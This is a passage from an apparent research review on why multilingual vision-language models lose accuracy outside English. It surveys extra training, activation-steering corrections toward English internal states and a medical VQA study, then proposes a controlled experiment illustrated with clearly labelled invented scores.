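| Model | English, no extra training | Six languages, no extra training | Six languages, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32.8% | 3.0% | 21.8% |
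| BLIP-2 | 39.5% | 3.6% | 16.3% |
| CLIP with a multilingual text encoder | 36.1% | 26.0% | 34.6% |

Further training narrowed the gap for all three models, but almost closed it only for the one whose text encoder had already been trained on the six languages. CLIP and BLIP-2 were originally trained mainly on English text, and roughly 6,000 training descriptions per language were not enough to make up for that. Hindi remained the hardest language for CLIP, at 9.2% after further training. This suggests that a model needs some ability in a language before training on captioned images can help much.

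The last column also makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is, because only the six other languages had the benefit of extra training, which would probably have improved English too. The problem is clearer in captioning. On COMET, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.629 in English. Training raised its score in the other languages from 0.464 to 0.655, apparently higher than in English. But before training, the model wrote long descriptions, while the reference captions were one short sentence, so part of the improvement came from writing shorter captions.

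The image-generation task includes a fairer comparison. Scale-RAE generates pictures from text that a Qwen language model has processed. Gheorghe and colleagues trained that language model so that a translated description produced nearly the same internal output as the English original. English was the target, so its score is a reasonable ceiling. On one measure of picture quality, English scored 26.8 and the other languages rose from 19.5 to 26.2, which closed about nine tenths of the gap. The training compared only the processed text and used no pictures. Han and colleagues got a similar but smaller improvement when they retrained the first layers of dual encoders on translations.

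Training VLMs on image questions in several languages has smaller effects on tests they were not trained for. *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared this with English-only training. On MTVQA, a multilingual set of questions about text in images, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 14.5% with a 3-billion-parameter backbone and from 13.1% to 14.0% with an 8-billion-parameter one. On the cultural questions of CVQA, both models gained only 0.3 points. Using several languages in the earlier stage of training and English afterwards lowered both MTVQA scores slightly.

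### Moving internal states toward English

Correcting the model's internal state while it runs requires no extra training, so any gain in accuracy can't come from something the model learned in that training. If the model represents a Thai question too differently from the same question in English, moving its internal state toward the English one should raise accuracy. If the gap comes from mistranslated questions or faulty scoring, the correction should have little effect. Like the CLAIM correction, it can't easily distinguish a poor grasp of the language from a weak connection between the language and the image.

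Trieu and colleagues' fact-checking method, also called ORBIT, starts with 372 examples that exist in both English and the other language. For each example, they run the model once on the English text and once with only the evidence translated. At the eighth layer, they average the internal states over the evidence tokens in each run and subtract the translated average from the English one. The mean of these differences across all the examples is the correction for evidence in that language, and they calculate a correction for claims the same way. When the model later checks a new claim, they add a small multiple of the evidence correction to every evidence token and a small multiple of the claim correction to every claim token.

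With evidence in low-resource languages, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points for Qwen3-VL, 1.7 for Gemma and 3.9 for LFM2-VL. With evidence in English and the other high-resource languages, it raised accuracy by 1.2, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, partly because many of the claims in that group were in other languages. The method therefore hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups for Qwen3-VL and LFM2-VL, and it widened the gap for Gemma.

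Some of the gain came simply from disturbing the model. On the six language combinations from the text-only test, the correction added 2.0, 3.2 and 5.8 points, while a random change of the same size added 0.5, 0.7 and 2.4. Adjusting only how readily the model chose each label made almost no difference to Qwen3-VL and Gemma but added 1.5 points to LFM2-VL.

Across the evidence languages, the farther the translated text was from the English text inside Qwen3-VL, the lower the model's accuracy, with a correlation of −0.99. A correlation over so few languages can't show that this distance causes the losses.

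Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cross-Lingual Degradation in Multilingual Medical VQA*, applied a more elaborate correction to questions about medical images. Their benchmark has 2,071 questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Thai, Arabic and Bulgarian. Google Translate drafted the translations, GPT-5.4 corrected the medical terms, and medical and language experts reviewed the result. The questions ask whether a finding is present, where it is, how severe it is, how it changed between two scans, or how it relates to the patient's history. The researchers used half of the questions to calculate the corrections and the other half to test them.

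For each question in the first half, they run the model on the same image with the English text and with the translation. They record the internal state at the last token of the prompt, in one of the middle layers, and calculate

shift = state with English text − state with translated text

The average shift over all questions of one type gives a general correction for the language. The researchers then sort the questions by the part of the body and by a second medical feature, such as the disease in question, and calculate the average shift for each group. When a new Thai question arrives, they compare its internal state with the average state of each group of Thai questions and choose the closest group on each of the two features. The final correction combines the general shift with these two:

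correction = language shift + (body-part shift + second medical shift) / 2

They add a tenth of this correction to the internal state, then rescale the result to the state's original length so that only the direction changes. The model then continues as usual.

The table shows averages over the four types of question, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results. English receives no correction.

| Model | English | Other seven languages | With correction | Share of gap closed |
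|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.2% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 54.3% | 48.8% | 50.9% | 38% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 62.2% | 55.1% | 56.9% | 25% |

The average gain was 2.38 points, and accuracy did not fall for any combination of model, language and question type. The largest gain was 6.33 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on Bulgarian questions that also required the patient's history. Its score rose from 62.7% to 69.0%, above the 64.8% it scored in English. This gain amounts to 18 more correct answers out of 284, and the largest of 84 results is usually partly due to chance.

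Qwen's results may also be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction by trying five values on this model, apparently on the test questions. They mainly compared the correction with no correction, so it is unclear how much a random change would have helped.

Experts had reviewed these translations, and the correction changed neither the questions nor the scoring, so the gains are evidence that part of the gap arises inside the model. The correction acts at the last token, where the model has already combined the question with the image, so it could be improving how the model understands the question, uses the image or chooses an answer. Applying the same correction to a matched task without images would help separate these possibilities. If accuracy rose there too, the correction would be improving the model's use of the language in general.

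### A more decisive experiment

None of these studies combines carefully checked translations with a full set of image controls. An experiment that did would start with questions that can't be answered without the picture. Native speakers would check the whole prompt, including the options and the instruction for replying, which Swastik R's first translation check left out. The images would stay large enough to read. The Indian audit reduced its images to roughly 512 by 512 pixels, which can blur small labels and lower the image gain in every language.

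The languages should include some with plentiful text but few captioned images, because a poor grasp of the language and a weak link between the language and images would have different effects there. The models should range from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones and, where possible, include pairs that differ only in their backbone.

Each model would answer every question with no image, a blank image, an image from another question, and the correct image. The difference in accuracy between the last two conditions shows how much the correct image's content helps.

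These four conditions are not enough to separate weak language from a weak link, since either can lower the image gain. The experiment therefore needs a fifth condition, in which a short English description replaces the image and contains the information needed for the answer. Dividing the gain from the real image by the gain from the description gives a version of the picture share from MVL-SIB:

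picture share = (real image − blank image) / (description − blank image)

The table shows invented scores for a four-option test. In the second row, the model interprets half of the questions correctly and answers the rest at random. In the third, it interprets them all correctly but connects their words poorly to the picture. In the fourth, it performs as well as it does in English, but bad translations and scoring errors turn a fifth of its correct answers into wrong ones.

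| Invented data | Blank | Wrong image | Real image | Description | Image gain | Picture share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 33% | 75% | 85% | 40 | 0.8 |
| Weak language | 30% | 29% | 50% | 55% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Weak link | 35% | 33% | 50% | 85% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Faulty test | 28% | 26% | 60% | 68% | 32 | 0.8 |

If scores fell in every condition and the picture's share of the score stayed the same, that would suggest the model is weak in the prompt's language. A weak link between the image and that language would lower only the score with the real image. A faulty test produces much the same pattern as weak language skills, but correcting it returns the scores to the English level, so the test has to be checked first.

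People who read the language should classify every reply that the scoring program can't parse as correct, wrong, a refusal or in another language. Otherwise, differences in how often a model declines to answer could distort the image gains, as in the Indian audit.

Partial understanding could still lower the picture share, as in MVL-SIB. To check, the researchers could ask the model to translate each question into English in a separate conversation and have native speakers grade the translations. If, on the questions the model translated correctly, the gap between languages persisted with real images but disappeared with descriptions, weak understanding of the language would be an unlikely cause.

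An experiment would need roughly 1,000 questions for a 5-point difference between two languages' image gains to be statistically significant at the 5% level, assuming gains as large as those in the table.

The same design could also help explain why accuracy was lower with the real image than with a blank one, if that happened. If the wrong image lowered accuracy as much as the real one, the cause would be the presence of a picture, whatever it showed. If the real image lowered accuracy more, something in its content would be leading the model to a wrong answer, perhaps through a word linked to the wrong object. Comparing these results with those for English prompts would then show whether the effect depended on the prompt language.
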